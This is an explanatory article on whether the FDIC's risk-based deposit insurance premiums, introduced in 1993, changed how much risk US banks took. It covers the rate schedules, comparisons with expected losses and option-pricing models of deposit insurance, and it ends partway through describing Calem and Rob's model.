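# Did risk-based deposit insurance premiums change how much risk US banks took?

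## What did US banks pay for deposit insurance after 1993?

Deposit insurance guarantees that a bank's customers will get their money back, up to a legal limit, if the bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that Congress created in 1933, has insured US bank deposits since 1934. Insured banks pay premiums, which the FDIC calls assessments, into a fund that it uses to repay depositors and wind up failed banks. Rates are given in cents per year for each $100 of deposits, or in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with a rate of 10 basis points owes 10 cents a year on every $100.

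For nearly sixty years, every bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance. In 1993 the FDIC began to charge riskier banks more, partly to raise money more fairly and partly hoping that banks would then take less risk. At first, the riskiest banks paid only 8 cents more per $100 of deposits than the safest.

### The trouble with a flat premium

The original rate was about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. From 1950, when the fund had passed $1 billion and bankers were complaining about the cost, the FDIC rebated part of the premiums, so most banks in effect paid less. Few people criticized this arrangement while bank failures were rare. In the 1980s, bank failures rose sharply, the rebates stopped, and critics began to attack the flat rate itself.

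The FDIC laid out the case against flat premiums in a 1990 report to Congress, *A Study of the Desirability and Feasibility of a Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premium System*. Without insurance, depositors who saw their bank move into riskier loans would demand more interest, so shareholders could not keep the whole gain from the extra risk. Insured depositors have no reason to demand more, because they get their money back either way. A flat premium does not rise with the bank's risk either, so the bank can make its portfolio riskier without paying anyone more. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

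The flat rate was also unfair to safer banks. Suppose two banks hold equal deposits and pay equal premiums, but one is five times as likely to fail. The safer bank is then paying for part of the riskier bank's insurance, which is called a cross-subsidy. The cheap insurance also helps the riskier bank grow.

The FDIC recognized that banks faced other restraints on risk-taking under flat pricing. Uninsured creditors, including large depositors, still had money to lose, as did shareholders with enough of their own capital invested. Examiners visited banks, and regulators could fine them, remove their managers and order them to stop unsafe practices. The FDIC described these sanctions as an implicit price of insurance that already rose with risk to some extent. Any explicit premium would be added to that implicit price.

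### How Congress came to require risk-based premiums

The FDIC had studied risk-based premiums in 1983 and again in 1986 but had no legal power to charge them. Political support for them grew as losses mounted. Nearly 1,500 banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report 1995* (1996), and the savings-and-loan industry collapsed in the same period.

In 1989 Congress made the FDIC the insurer of thrifts, the savings institutions that lend mainly for housing. From then until 2006 the agency ran two funds, the Bank Insurance Fund (the bank fund) and the Savings Association Insurance Fund (the thrift fund). Congress gave the funds a target of $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits and told the FDIC to study premiums that varied with risk. The resulting 1990 report recommended such premiums, but warned that banks in trouble might have to pay more "at a time when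 they can least afford it", and that any resulting rise in the fund's losses would undo part of the benefit.

By the end of 1991 the FDIC's bank insurance fund had a deficit of $7 billion. More than 1,000 commercial banks, with combined assets above $500 billion, were then on the FDIC's list of problem institutions, according to *A Remarkable Turnaround*, a chapter of the agency's own history. That December Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which required the FDIC to have risk-based premiums in place by 1994. When setting them, the FDIC had to consider how likely each bank was to cause a loss, how large the loss might be, and how much revenue the fund needed. Until the fund reached its target, premiums had to raise at least as much as a flat rate of 23 basis points would have.

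The FDIC had to use the same premiums to charge banks for risk and to refill its empty insurance fund. It began charging risk-based premiums on January 1, 1993, a year before the legal deadline.

### Nine categories

The FDIC sorted banks by their capital and by their supervisors' opinion of them. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a study by FDIC staff, describes the method in detail.

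Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. The FDIC used three measures of it. Two compare capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. One of these counts all eligible capital, and the other counts only the most solid kind, called Tier 1. The third measure, the leverage ratio, compares Tier 1 capital with unweighted assets.

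| Capital group | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| 2: Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| 3: Less than adequately capitalized | below 8% | below 4% | below 4% |

A bank had to pass all three of a group's tests to belong to group 1 or group 2, and a bank that failed any of group 2's tests was placed in group 3. (Banks with the best examination grade could get into group 2 with a leverage ratio of 3 percent.) Regulators had already begun using the same thresholds in December 1992 for Prompt Corrective Action, a set of rules that restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls. A bank that fell below a threshold after that date therefore faced both a higher premium and stricter supervision, which makes it hard to tell which of the two it responded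 to.

Within each capital group, the FDIC placed banks in one of three supervisory groups, based mainly on their CAMELS ratings. The CAMELS rating is a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) that examiners give each bank, covering capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It was called CAMEL until supervisors added the last item in 1996. A rating of 1 or 2 normally put a bank in group A, a 3 in group B, and a 4 or 5 in group C, but the FDIC could depart from the rating if it had other information about a bank's condition.

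Three capital groups and three supervisory groups combine to make nine categories, from 1A, the best, to 3C, the worst. Anyone who knew a bank's category could have inferred something about its confidential rating, so the FDIC restricted disclosure of the category too.

Some bankers wanted a formula based on public numbers, without examiners' opinions. The FDIC refused, arguing that supervisors learn more about a bank from regular contact than from its accounts. It kept the capital ratios because they gave a weak bank something definite to improve and a quick reward for improving it. Congress had told the agency to consider the concentrations of different assets and liabilities, but a 1A bank that moved into riskier lending would generally go on paying the 1A rate until its capital fell below a threshold or its examiners downgraded it.

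### The 1993 rates

The first schedule applied to both funds. Rates are in basis points, that is, cents per year per $100 of domestic deposits.

| 1993 schedule | Group A (rated 1 or 2) | Group B (rated 3) | Group C (rated 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Well capitalized | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| 2: Adequately capitalized | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| 3: Less than adequately capitalized | 29 | 30 | 31 |

A bank with $100 million of domestic deposits owed $230,000 a year in category 1A, the best category. If its examiners lowered its rating from 2 to 3 while its capital stayed strong, it moved to 1B and owed $260,000. In 3C, the worst category, it was short of capital, had one of the two worst ratings, and owed $310,000. The premium spread, the difference between the best and worst categories, was $80,000 a year, or about a third of the 1A premium.

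Moving to the next riskier category added 3 basis points to the premium rate for the safest banks, but only 1 for the banks closest to failure. A bank with $100 million in deposits that lost enough capital to fall from 2C to 3C paid another $10,000 a year.

Thrifts were in worse condition than banks in these years, but on average they paid only about half a cent more per $100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank and Thrift Deposit Insurance Premiums*.

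### Where the banks sat

Few institutions paid anything but the lowest rate. The FDIC published this count for December 31, 1995:

| Category | Bank fund: institutions | Share | Thrift fund: institutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 9,646 | 93.5% | 2,288 | 90.5% |
| 1B | 431 | 4.2% | 139 | 5.5% |
| 1C | 92 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2A | 75 | 0.7% | 27 | 1.1% |
| 2B | 22 | 0.2% | 21 | 0.8% |
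| 2C | 32 | 0.3% | 27 | 1.1% |
| 3A | 3 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 3B | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 3C | 17 | 0.2% | 6 | 0.2% |

Some institutions appear in both columns because they held deposits insured by both funds. The thrift-fund column includes 801 members of the bank fund, and the bank-fund column includes 75 members of the thrift fund.

Seventeen of more than ten thousand institutions were in the bank fund's highest-rate category. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, told the FDIC that the share in 1A, the lowest-rate category, had risen from 60 percent in 1993 to 90 percent in 1995. It credited the premiums, but banks were also earning record profits in those years and would have moved into better categories anyway.

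### Why the range was so narrow

When the FDIC proposed the system in 1992, it acknowledged that premiums would probably differ less between risk categories than expected losses did, and that safer banks would continue to subsidize riskier ones. Garnett and colleagues report that the agency saw the schedule as a reasonable first step away from the flat rate.

The need for revenue was one reason the rate for the best category, 1A, could not fall far below the average. The insurance fund was empty, and the law required premiums to average 23 basis points. Most banks were in 1A, so most of the money had to come from them. As banks recovered and more of them qualified for 1A, a cut in that rate would have required larger increases for the rest. If each category's share of deposits matched its share of institutions, a cut of one basis point for 1A would have required an increase of 1.5 basis points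 for all the others when 60 percent of institutions were in 1A, and about 14 basis points when 93.5 percent were.

The FDIC set the lowest rate as high as 23 to collect the minimum revenue Congress required. Congress set no maximum for what a weak bank paid, but the FDIC kept the highest rate at 31 because it feared that large premiums might push a struggling bank into failure, which the fund would then have to pay for. The FDIC also thought its position was awkward because it was a public body and the only deposit insurer available, so a bank that found the price ruinous had nowhere else to go.

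Before the risk-based system became permanent, 96 commenters wrote to the FDIC about the spread between the lowest and highest premium rates, and 75 of them wanted it wider. The board agreed in principle in June 1993 but left the rates unchanged, because widening the spread while collecting the same total revenue would have sharply raised premiums for the weakest banks.

Two years later, the board reconsidered the danger that a wider spread in premiums would cause weak banks to fail. *Assessments* (1995), an FDIC rule, describes a simulation that widened the spread from 8 basis points to 27 and assumed that the weaker banks would bear the whole 19-point increase as a higher cost of funds. Very few banks failed in the simulation beyond those that supervisors already expected to fail. That suggests the board could have set a wider spread in 1993, although the industry was much healthier by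 the time of the simulation.

Before settling the system, the FDIC also considered creating a separate "minimal-risk" category within 1A, with a lower rate, but it dropped the idea. It had foreseen that most banks would end up in 1A and would then have little financial reason to become safer. A bank with a rating of 1 and capital far above the threshold paid the same rate as a bank with a rating of 2 and capital just above it. Most of the 108 letters the FDIC received favored the new category, but the writers could not agree on how to define minimal risk. A suggestion to use private agencies' ratings of bank debt drew a number of objections, including that the agencies have different information and incentives from the FDIC. A discount for the safest banks would also have meant higher rates for all other banks, including weak ones.

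The complaint came up again in the 1995 comments, when Wells Fargo said that 90 percent of banks did not belong in the lowest-risk category. The FDIC still kept its nine categories.

### The 1996 rates

In May 1993 the FDIC expected the bank fund to reach its target in 2002 (FDIC 1995), but the fund reached it in May 1995. The requirement that rates average 23 basis points then lapsed for banks. The FDIC cut their rates twice, to 4 to 31 basis points from June 1995 and to 0 to 27 from January 1996. Thrift-fund rates stayed at 23 to 31 basis points until that fund also reached its target and moved to the new rates in October 1996.

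| 1996 schedule | Group A (rated 1 or 2) | Group B (rated 3) | Group C (rated 4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Well capitalized | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| 2: Adequately capitalized | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 3: Less than adequately capitalized | 10 | 24 | 27 |

The lowest rate fell from 23 basis points to zero, according to the rate tables, including Garnett and colleagues' own. In one passage, Garnett and colleagues write that it fell from 27.

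In category 1A, the annual bill for the bank with $100 million of deposits fell from $230,000 to $2,000, because the rate was now zero and only a legal minimum of $1,000 per half-year applied. The bank would owe $30,000 in 1B, $170,000 in 1C and $270,000 in 3C. The FDIC widened the spread between the lowest and highest rates from 8 basis points to 27 without raising any rate. It cut the rate for the strongest banks by 23 basis points and the rate for the weakest by 4.

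In both 1993 and 1996, a 1A bank paid 3 basis points more if its rating fell from 2 to 3, or if it went from well capitalized to adequately capitalized. The penalty for larger declines increased, especially for a well-capitalized bank whose rating fell to 4 or 5. Such a bank paid 6 basis points more than a 1A bank in 1993 and 17 more in 1996.

The FDIC was uneasy about charging a zero rate. In *Assessments; Adjustment of Assessment Rate Schedule for BIF-Assessable Deposits* (1995), the notice that introduced the new rates, it pointed out that about 55 percent of the institutions that failed between 1980 and 1994 had been rated 1 or 2 three years earlier. It explained that such banks would pay nothing because their past premiums had built a fund of more than $25 billion, not because it judged that they posed almost no risk.

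That reasoning applied better to old banks than to new ones, which could join and be insured without having contributed anything. It also applied less well to growing banks, because a 1A bank could now insure more deposits at no extra cost. A bank with $10 billion of deposits paid the same $1,000 per half-year as a bank with $10 million. At the 1993 rate, the larger bank would have owed $23 million a year. The bank fund's premium income fell accordingly, from $5.6 billion in 1994 to $25 million in 1997, according to the FDIC.

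The Deposit Insurance Funds Act of September 1996 made the zero rate mandatory by barring the FDIC from charging premiums to well-capitalized, highly rated banks while their fund held reserves of at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. About 95 percent of institutions were in this group, so most banks paid no premium for roughly ten years, until Congress removed the restriction in 2006.

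## How far did the premiums fall short of the differences in risk?

The FDIC later estimated that a bank in category 3C, the weakest, cost the insurance fund about 93 basis points a year more than a bank in 1A, the strongest. The 8-point spread in the 1993 schedule covered less than a tenth of that difference, and a spread of 27 points covered less than a third.

### What each category cost the fund

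The expected loss on a bank is the chance that it fails, multiplied by the amount of insured money in it and the share of that money the insurer cannot recover. This is the average cost of insuring banks of that kind. In its *Options Paper August 2000* (2000), which set out possible reforms, the FDIC called a premium equal to the expected loss the most straightforward approach. Such premiums would cover the fund's losses in the long run.

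Between 1986 and 1992 the FDIC lost about 14.5 cents for every dollar of assets in the banks that failed, according to Gary Fissel (1994) in *Risk Measurement, Actuarially-Fair Deposit Insurance Premiums and the FDIC's Risk-Related Premium System*, a paper in the agency's journal. Banks paid premiums on their domestic deposits, which averaged about 64 percent of their assets. The loss was therefore about 22.5 cents for every dollar of domestic deposits in the failed banks.

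A bank with a 1 percent chance of failing within five years has roughly a 0.2 percent chance of failing in any one year. If a failure costs 22.5 percent of deposits, the expected loss is 4.5 basis points a year, or $45,000 for a bank with $100 million of deposits. If the five-year chance of failure is 20 percent, the expected loss is 90 basis points a year, or $900,000. These estimates ignore interest and deposit growth.

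The FDIC's *Keeping the Promise* (2001), a set of proposals for reforming deposit insurance, estimates the premium that would have covered losses in each of the nine categories. The estimates have a five-year horizon and are based on failures and losses from 1984 to 1999, a period with both a banking crisis and a boom. The table compares these estimates with the premiums. The last three columns give the difference between each category and 1A, all in basis points a year.

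| Category | Expected loss | Expected loss above 1A | 1993 premium above 1A | 1996 premium above 1A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3.7 | – | – | – |
| 1B | 8.9 | 5.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1C | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6 | 17 |
| 2A | 10.3 | 6.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2B | 20.7 | 17.0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2C | 50.3 | 46.6 | 7 | 24 |
| 3A | 19.8 | 16.1 | 6 | 10 |
| 3B | 41.6 | 37.9 | 7 | 24 |
| 3C | 96.8 | 93.1 | 8 | 27 |

A bank in 3C cost the fund about 26 times as much as a bank in 1A, but in 1993 it paid only a third more. If a failure costs the fund 22.5 percent of the bank's deposits, these cost estimates correspond to a chance of failing within five years of about 0.8 percent in 1A and 22 percent in 3C.

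The 1993 premiums fell furthest short for the riskiest banks. When a 1A bank's rating dropped to 3, its premium rose by 3 basis points and its expected cost to the fund rose by about 5, so the higher premium covered more than half of the added risk. For a bank in 3C, the extra premium covered less than a tenth of the added risk. When an undercapitalized bank's rating fell from 3 to 4, its expected cost rose by 55 basis points and its premium by 1.

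The 1996 schedule came closer to matching the differences in risk. The 17-point step from 1A to 1C slightly exceeded the 14 points of added risk, and most of the other large steps covered between half and two-thirds of the difference. The spread between 1A and 3C still covered less than a third of the difference in risk.

In 1993, only banks in categories 2C, 3B and 3C paid less than their expected loss. Banks in 1A paid 23 basis points against an expected loss of 3.7, because they were rebuilding the fund. The cut in rates left banks in every category paying less than their expected loss in 1996.

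These estimates are averages over a period that included the worst bank failures since the 1930s. Prompt Corrective Action, which began in December 1992, may have made later failures rarer or less costly. The FDIC had based its original rates on an even narrower record, bank failures from 1988 to 1992. It had still not updated that analysis when its Office of Inspector General audited the system in *Consideration of Safety and Soundness Examination Results and Other Relevant Information* (2006). If true losses were half the 2001 estimates, the 3-basis-point step from 1A to 1B would have been about right and the 1996 step to 1C would have been too large. The difference in losses between 1A and 3C would still have been about 47 basis points, well above either premium spread.

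### Fissel's time-to-failure model

Fissel had already compared the 1993 premiums with risk in a different way. He followed 9,435 banks for five years from the end of 1987, during which 571 failed. He then fitted a proportional hazards model, which uses a bank's characteristics to estimate how long it will survive.

Fissel's model used seven characteristics. Two identified banks that were already in trouble: a rating of 4 or 5, and a serious shortage of capital. Four came from the bank's accounts: the capital ratio, the riskiness of the assets, bad loans not covered by reserves, and profitability. The last was the change in housing permits in the bank's state, used as a sign of where the local economy was heading. The model correctly classified 81 percent of the banks that failed and 88 percent of those that survived, but Fissel tested it on the same banks he had used to build it.

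Fissel used each bank's estimated survival to calculate an actuarially fair premium, at which the insurer expects to collect as much as it pays out, after allowing for interest. How long a bank survives matters because it pays premiums every period until it fails, and the FDIC then pays once. Fissel's example was a life insurance policy that pays $100. Half the customers die in the first period and the rest in the second, so they pay an average of one and a half premiums each. At 3 percent interest, the fair premium is $64.41 per period.

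Before comparing his results with the FDIC's rates, Fissel subtracted the part of each premium that was refilling the fund. He put this part at 11 basis points for every bank, which left a risk charge of 12 basis points for the best category, 1A, and 20 for the worst, 3C. The model's fair premiums were 7.12 and 107.51 basis points. Under the model, the worst category should have paid about 15 times as much for risk as the best, but it paid 1.67 times as much.

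The figure of 11 was uncertain. It would have been 14 if the fund reached its target in 1997, or 4.3 if it took the full 15 years the law allowed. Subtracting the same amount from every rate leaves the spread at 8 basis points, whichever figure is used.

The FDIC charged an average of 13.4 basis points for risk, against a fair average of 10, so it collected enough money overall. Banks with ratings of 1 to 3 paid somewhat more than their fair premium, and banks with ratings of 4 or 5 paid much less than theirs.

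Fissel found little wrong with the order of the categories. Excluding 3A and 3B, which had only two and six banks, the model's ranking matched the ranking by actual failures except that 1C and 2B were swapped, and the FDIC charged those two the same rate anyway. The FDIC had identified the riskier banks reasonably well but charged them too little.

The capital groups had a weakness because they relied on the figures that banks reported. The Office of Inspector General found 28 institutions, with $15.5 billion of assets, that in the first half of 2005 paid the rate for well-capitalized banks with poor ratings even though examiners had judged their capital deficient.

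Fissel's data came from a period of many failures, so his fair premiums may be too high for calmer years. But the FDIC got a similar range in 2000 by combining the default history of corporate bonds with its own losses on large failed banks. The resulting premiums ran from zero for the best bond ratings to about 120 basis points for the worst. That method has a different weakness, since the default rates came from all industries and few banking companies had ratings that poor.

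### What a private insurer would have charged

All these estimates cover only average losses. Banks tend to fail together in recessions, when losses are hardest to bear, so a private insurer would charge extra for the risk. Duffie, Jarrow and colleagues (2003), in *Market Pricing of Deposit Insurance*, developed a method for estimating the market price of deposit insurance by combining statistical models of bank failure with the prices of banks' debt, which reflect what investors demand for bearing the risk of default.

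The FDIC considered including such a charge in its 2001 proposals but rejected it, noting that it would make premiums much higher and more volatile. Expected loss is therefore a low benchmark, and the premiums for weak banks were still well below it.

### How the premiums looked to a bank

A bank deciding whether to take more risk would compare the premium with its profit, whatever the cost to the fund. The median insured institution in 2000 had $81 million of assets and owed premiums on $65.2 million of deposits. If its yearly after-tax profit were 1.1 percent of its assets, about average for banks in the mid-1990s, it would earn $891,000.

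| Difference in rate | Extra premium per year | Share of profit, ignoring tax | Share of profit, after tax relief at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points: 1A to 1B, both schedules | $19,560 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 8 points: 1A to 3C, 1993 | $52,160 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 17 points: 1A to 1C, 1996 | $110,840 | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| 27 points: 1A to 3C, 1996 | $176,040 | 19.8% | 12.8% |
| 93.1 points: 1A to 3C, at expected loss | $607,012 | 68.1% | 44.3% |

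The last column assumes that the bank deducts the premium from its taxable income, so the government in effect pays 35 percent of it. Large banks rely less on deposits, so the spread in premiums was a smaller share of their profit. Before tax relief, the 1993 spread equaled 4.8 percent of profit for a bank with $10 billion of assets and $6.5 billion of deposits.

The first row matters most for a healthy bank, which would rarely expect to fall all the way to 3C but might well drop one grade if it changed its strategy. It would then pay an extra 3 basis points on its deposits, or about 2.4 on its assets. Riskier loans would cover the higher premium if they raised the bank's yearly income by more than 0.024 percent of assets, though the bank would also face closer supervision.

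The shares understate the burden on weak banks. Banks in 3C would seldom have earned 1.1 percent, and many were losing money, so even 8 basis points could matter to them.

### Differences inside the best category

More than nine in ten banks were in 1A and paid the same premium, though they differed considerably in risk. According to the FDIC's options paper, banks rated 2 had failed within five years more than two and a half times as often as banks rated 1 since 1984. In Fissel's model, the fair premium rose slightly more between ratings 1 and 2 than between ratings 2 and 3, but a downgrade from 1 to 2 did not raise a bank's actual premium, while a downgrade from 2 to 3 did.

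Bloecher, Seale and Vilim (2003), in *Options for Pricing Federal Deposit Insurance*, used a model based on banks' published accounts to estimate each 1A bank's chance of failing within five years. The model looks at overdue loans, foreclosed property, earnings, capital and reliance on less stable funding. This is how the banks that met the 1A standard were distributed:

| Year-end | Up to 0.5% | 0.5% to 2% | 2% to 4.5% | Above 4.5% |
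|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 28.6% | 48.9% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| 1990 | 36.5% | 49.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 55.5% | 38.7% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| 2002 | 42.3% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 3.2% |

If a failure costs the insurer 22.5 percent of deposits, a 0.5 percent chance of failure implies an expected loss of about 2 basis points a year, and a 4.5 percent chance implies about 20. The riskiest 1A banks were therefore about as costly to insure as the average bank in 2B or 3A. From 1996, banks in those two categories paid 10 basis points, while 1A banks paid nothing. When Bloecher and colleagues used the model to rank past 1A banks by risk and divided them into thirds, the riskiest third consistently had the most downgrades and failures afterward.

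The variation arose partly because the premium categories identified banks already in difficulty better than banks whose risks would show up later. In Fissel's data, the best predictors of failure within two years were capital, earnings and a poor rating. Over five years, the riskiness of a bank's assets and the volume of its bad loans mattered more.

Some differences in risk did not show up in banks' published accounts either. The FDIC gave the example of two banks that report the same amounts of consumer and mortgage lending, although one specializes in borrowers with poor credit and the other lends conservatively. Examiners could tell such banks apart, but they visited most banks only about every 18 months.

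New banks were an especially clear case of unpriced risk. Based on losses from 1985 to 1999, the FDIC estimated that premiums for a bank's first five years would have to exceed 20 basis points to cover its expected cost. That is more than five times the average for 1A and above the 17 points that a 1C bank paid from 1996. Yet the FDIC treated new banks as well capitalized in their first premium period, so a new bank with a good rating started in 1A. In March 2000, the 844 banks and thrifts that had opened since the funds reached their targets held more than $44 billion of insured deposits, and most had never paid premiums. Keeping the funds at their target ratio required about $550 million of reserves for those deposits, and older institutions had supplied that money.

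Fast growth had the same effect on the fund. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 1999, one bank increased its insured deposits from $19 million to $1.2 billion without buying another bank. At its target of $1.25 per $100 of insured deposits, the fund needed nearly $15 million more in reserves to cover the new deposits. Another bank's insured deposits fell from $763 million to $423 million over the same years. This second bank paid considerably more in premiums during the 1990s, although the first had almost three times as much in insured deposits by the end of 1999.

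Banks in category 1A paid no extra premium for rapid growth in either insured deposits or lending. In early 2000 an investment company began moving customers' money into insured accounts at its own banks, whose insured deposits grew by $12 billion in three months. Such growth shrinks the insurance fund relative to the deposits it covers, even if the banks invest the money safely. Rapid lending growth often means that a bank is accepting weaker borrowers, and an FDIC study of the 1980s crisis had linked it to a higher chance of failure.

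In 2001 the FDIC illustrated how it might divide 1A banks into three groups paying 1, 3 and 6 basis points. For the median bank, the highest rate would have cost about $33,000 a year more than the lowest, less than 4 percent of the profit assumed above. Premiums of that size would hardly have endangered a healthy bank. So the fear of causing failures, which can explain why the FDIC charged the weakest banks so little, does not explain why all 1A banks paid the same.

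## What should a small premium difference do, in theory?

A premium far below a bank's expected cost to the insurer can still deter the bank from taking more risk, if it costs the owners more than they would gain from the risk. Economists have modeled that gain in several ways, and the models differ on what the 1993 schedule should have done.

### Deposit insurance as an option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that deposit insurance gives a bank's owners a put option on the bank's assets. A put option is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. If the assets become worth less than the deposits, the owners can walk away, and the insurer takes the assets and pays the depositors in full. In effect, the owners have sold the assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits.

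Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $95 million of deposits, so the owners' stake is $5 million. The bank makes a bet that is equally likely to leave its assets at $110 million or $90 million. The owners end up with either $15 million or nothing, which averages $7.5 million. The bet doesn't change the average value of the bank's assets, but it makes the owners $2.5 million better off on average, because half the time the insurer loses $5 million. Economists call this risk-shifting. The shareholders keep the gains from higher risk while the insurer bears more of the possible loss.

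Merton valued the option with a formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973 for options on shares. Laeven (2002), in *Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance*, gives a version per dollar of deposits. For a bank that pays no dividends, it is:

g = Φ(σ√T − h) − (V/D) × Φ(−h), where h = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

- g is the value of the insurance per dollar of deposits.
- V is the market value of the bank's assets.
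- D is the amount the bank owes its depositors.
- σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return.
- T is the time in years until the insurer next checks the bank and closes it if it is insolvent.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If deposits are 95 percent of assets, V/D is 1.0526. With a year until the next check and a volatility of 2 percent, h is 2.575 and g is 0.005315 − 1.0526 × 0.005017, or about 0.000034, so the insurance is worth about 0.3 cents per $100 of deposits. Doubling the volatility to 4 percent lowers h to 1.302 and raises the value of the insurance to about 19 cents per $100. For a bank with $100 million of deposits, that is an increase from about $3,400 to $194,000 a year.

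The increase is so large because the bank fails only if its assets lose about 5 percent of their value. A loss of that size is rare at 2 percent volatility, where it is two and a half standard deviations, but at 4 percent volatility it is only one and a quarter.

The bank's capital matters as much as its volatility. The table gives the value of the insurance in basis points, from the same formula:

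| Deposits as a share of assets | 2% volatility | 4% volatility | Gain to owners from doubling volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| 98% | 16.5 | 79.3 | 62.8 |

A bank with 10 percent capital gains almost nothing at the insurer's expense by doubling its volatility, while a bank with 2 percent gains a great deal. In *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, Acker and Jacewitz applied the formula to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a constant value. They also found that volatility affected the price of insurance less when an issuer had more capital.

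A flat premium, however high, does not reduce the owners' gain from taking extra risk. To remove that gain for the bank with 95 percent deposits, the premium would have to rise by 19 basis points when volatility doubled.

The formula assumes that the bank's only debts are insured deposits, that its volatility stays constant, and that the insurer closes an insolvent bank at the next check. *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the UK* (1995), a Bank of England study of eight large banks, found that the value of the insurance depends crucially on when the authorities close a troubled bank. If they let an insolvent bank keep operating, its owners have longer to gamble on a recovery.

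Nobody can observe the market value or volatility of a bank's assets directly, so Laeven inferred them from share prices for 144 listed banks in 14 economies. The resulting insurance values were higher in countries that had banking crises and were somewhat useful for predicting which banks would get into trouble. The formula therefore seems to reflect real differences in risk, although its value for any one bank is a rough estimate.

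Banks also seem to respond to the value of the option. If insurance is too cheap for risky banks, they should want more insured deposits. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* (Flanagan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on US banks from 1986 to 2023. When a bank's share of bad loans was one standard deviation higher, it had 1.7 percent more deposits and offered higher interest on insured ones. The higher interest suggests that the banks were seeking the deposits, since they could have paid less if customers had been eager to deposit more anyway.

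### When a higher premium deters risk

In *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, FDIC economist Shoukry (2024) sets out when a higher premium makes a bank choose less risk. He starts from the worst case, a bank whose profit always rises with its risk if the premium is flat. The insurer then sets a risk limit, α₀. A bank at or below the limit pays a low premium, p₀, and a bank above it pays a higher one, p₁.

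Such a bank has two sensible choices. It can reduce its risk to α₀ and pay the low premium, or it can take the maximum risk, which we can call α₁, and pay the high one. If π(α, p) is its profit at risk α and premium p, it chooses the lower risk when:

π(α₁, p₀) − π(α₁, p₁) > π(α₁, p₀) − π(α₀, p₀)

The left side is the profit a risky bank loses to the higher premium, and the right side is the profit it would give up by becoming safer. Because both sides begin with the same term, the condition holds when the bank earns more by being safe and paying p₀ than by being risky and paying p₁.

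The bank can reduce the left side by avoiding part of the premium, for example by replacing deposits with borrowing that the FDIC does not charge for. The condition therefore depends on what the premium costs the bank after such adjustments.

Suppose a bank with $100 million of deposits can earn an extra $60,000 a year by taking more risk. It pays no premium if it stays safe. If it becomes risky, it must pay a premium on its deposits, but it can reduce them to $60 million by replacing $40 million with other borrowing, which costs $10,000 a year more in interest.

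| | Premium of 8 basis points | Premium of 17 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the bank keeps all its deposits | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| Cost after it replaces $40 million | $58,000 | $112,000 |
| Extra profit from risk | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Is the bank better off safe? | No | Yes |

The 8-point premium would have deterred this bank if it could not have changed its funding. The 17-point premium deters it either way.

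Shoukry points out that meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient. A bank may have good reason to become safer but be unable to because of its location, competitors or what its managers know how to do. The condition also assumes that the higher premium is certain and immediate, but the FDIC raised it only after a bank's capital or rating worsened.

### A bank that looks ahead

Failure also costs the owners the profits the bank would have earned in later years. If those profits are worth $10 million today, a strategy that adds one percentage point to the chance of failure costs the owners $100,000 in expected future profits, in addition to the capital they might lose. A profitable bank therefore has a reason to be careful even when its insurance is cheap.

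Calem and Rob (1997), in *The Impact of Capital-Based Regulation on Bank Risk-Taking*, built a model that includes these future profits. The bank's total assets are fixed at 1, and each year it goes through the same steps:

1. The bank starts with capital C and deposits of 1 − C. It puts a share R of its assets into risky loans and the rest into a safe asset.
2. It pays interest and an insurance premium on its deposits. If its capital is below the required level, C*, it also pays a surcharge.
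3. A random share of the risky loans is lost. What remains after the bank has paid its depositors is its new capital.
4. If the new capital is above C*, the owners take out the excess. If it is below C* but above zero, they get nothing, and the bank starts the next year undercapitalized. If nothing remains, the bank closes, the FDIC covers the loss, and the owners lose all future profits.

The bank chooses R to maximize its value to its owners, W(C):

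W(C) = the largest possible value of E[this year's payout] + δ × E[W(next year's capital)]

E stands for the expected value, and W is zero if the bank has closed. The discount factor δ is 0.91, so the owners treat a dollar next year as worth 91 cents now. The equation has no exact solution, so Calem and Rob solved it numerically for each level of capital.

The deposit costs were based on US commercial banks with at least $300 million of assets between 1984 and 1993. The required capital was 6 percent of assets. Deposits cost 5 percent a year, including the basic premium, and the safe asset earned 6 percent, like Treasury bills. In the first calibration, the risky loans promised 11.3 percent but returned only 6.2 percent on average after losses. Losses were 2 percent or less half the time, but 15 percent or more in one year out of twenty.

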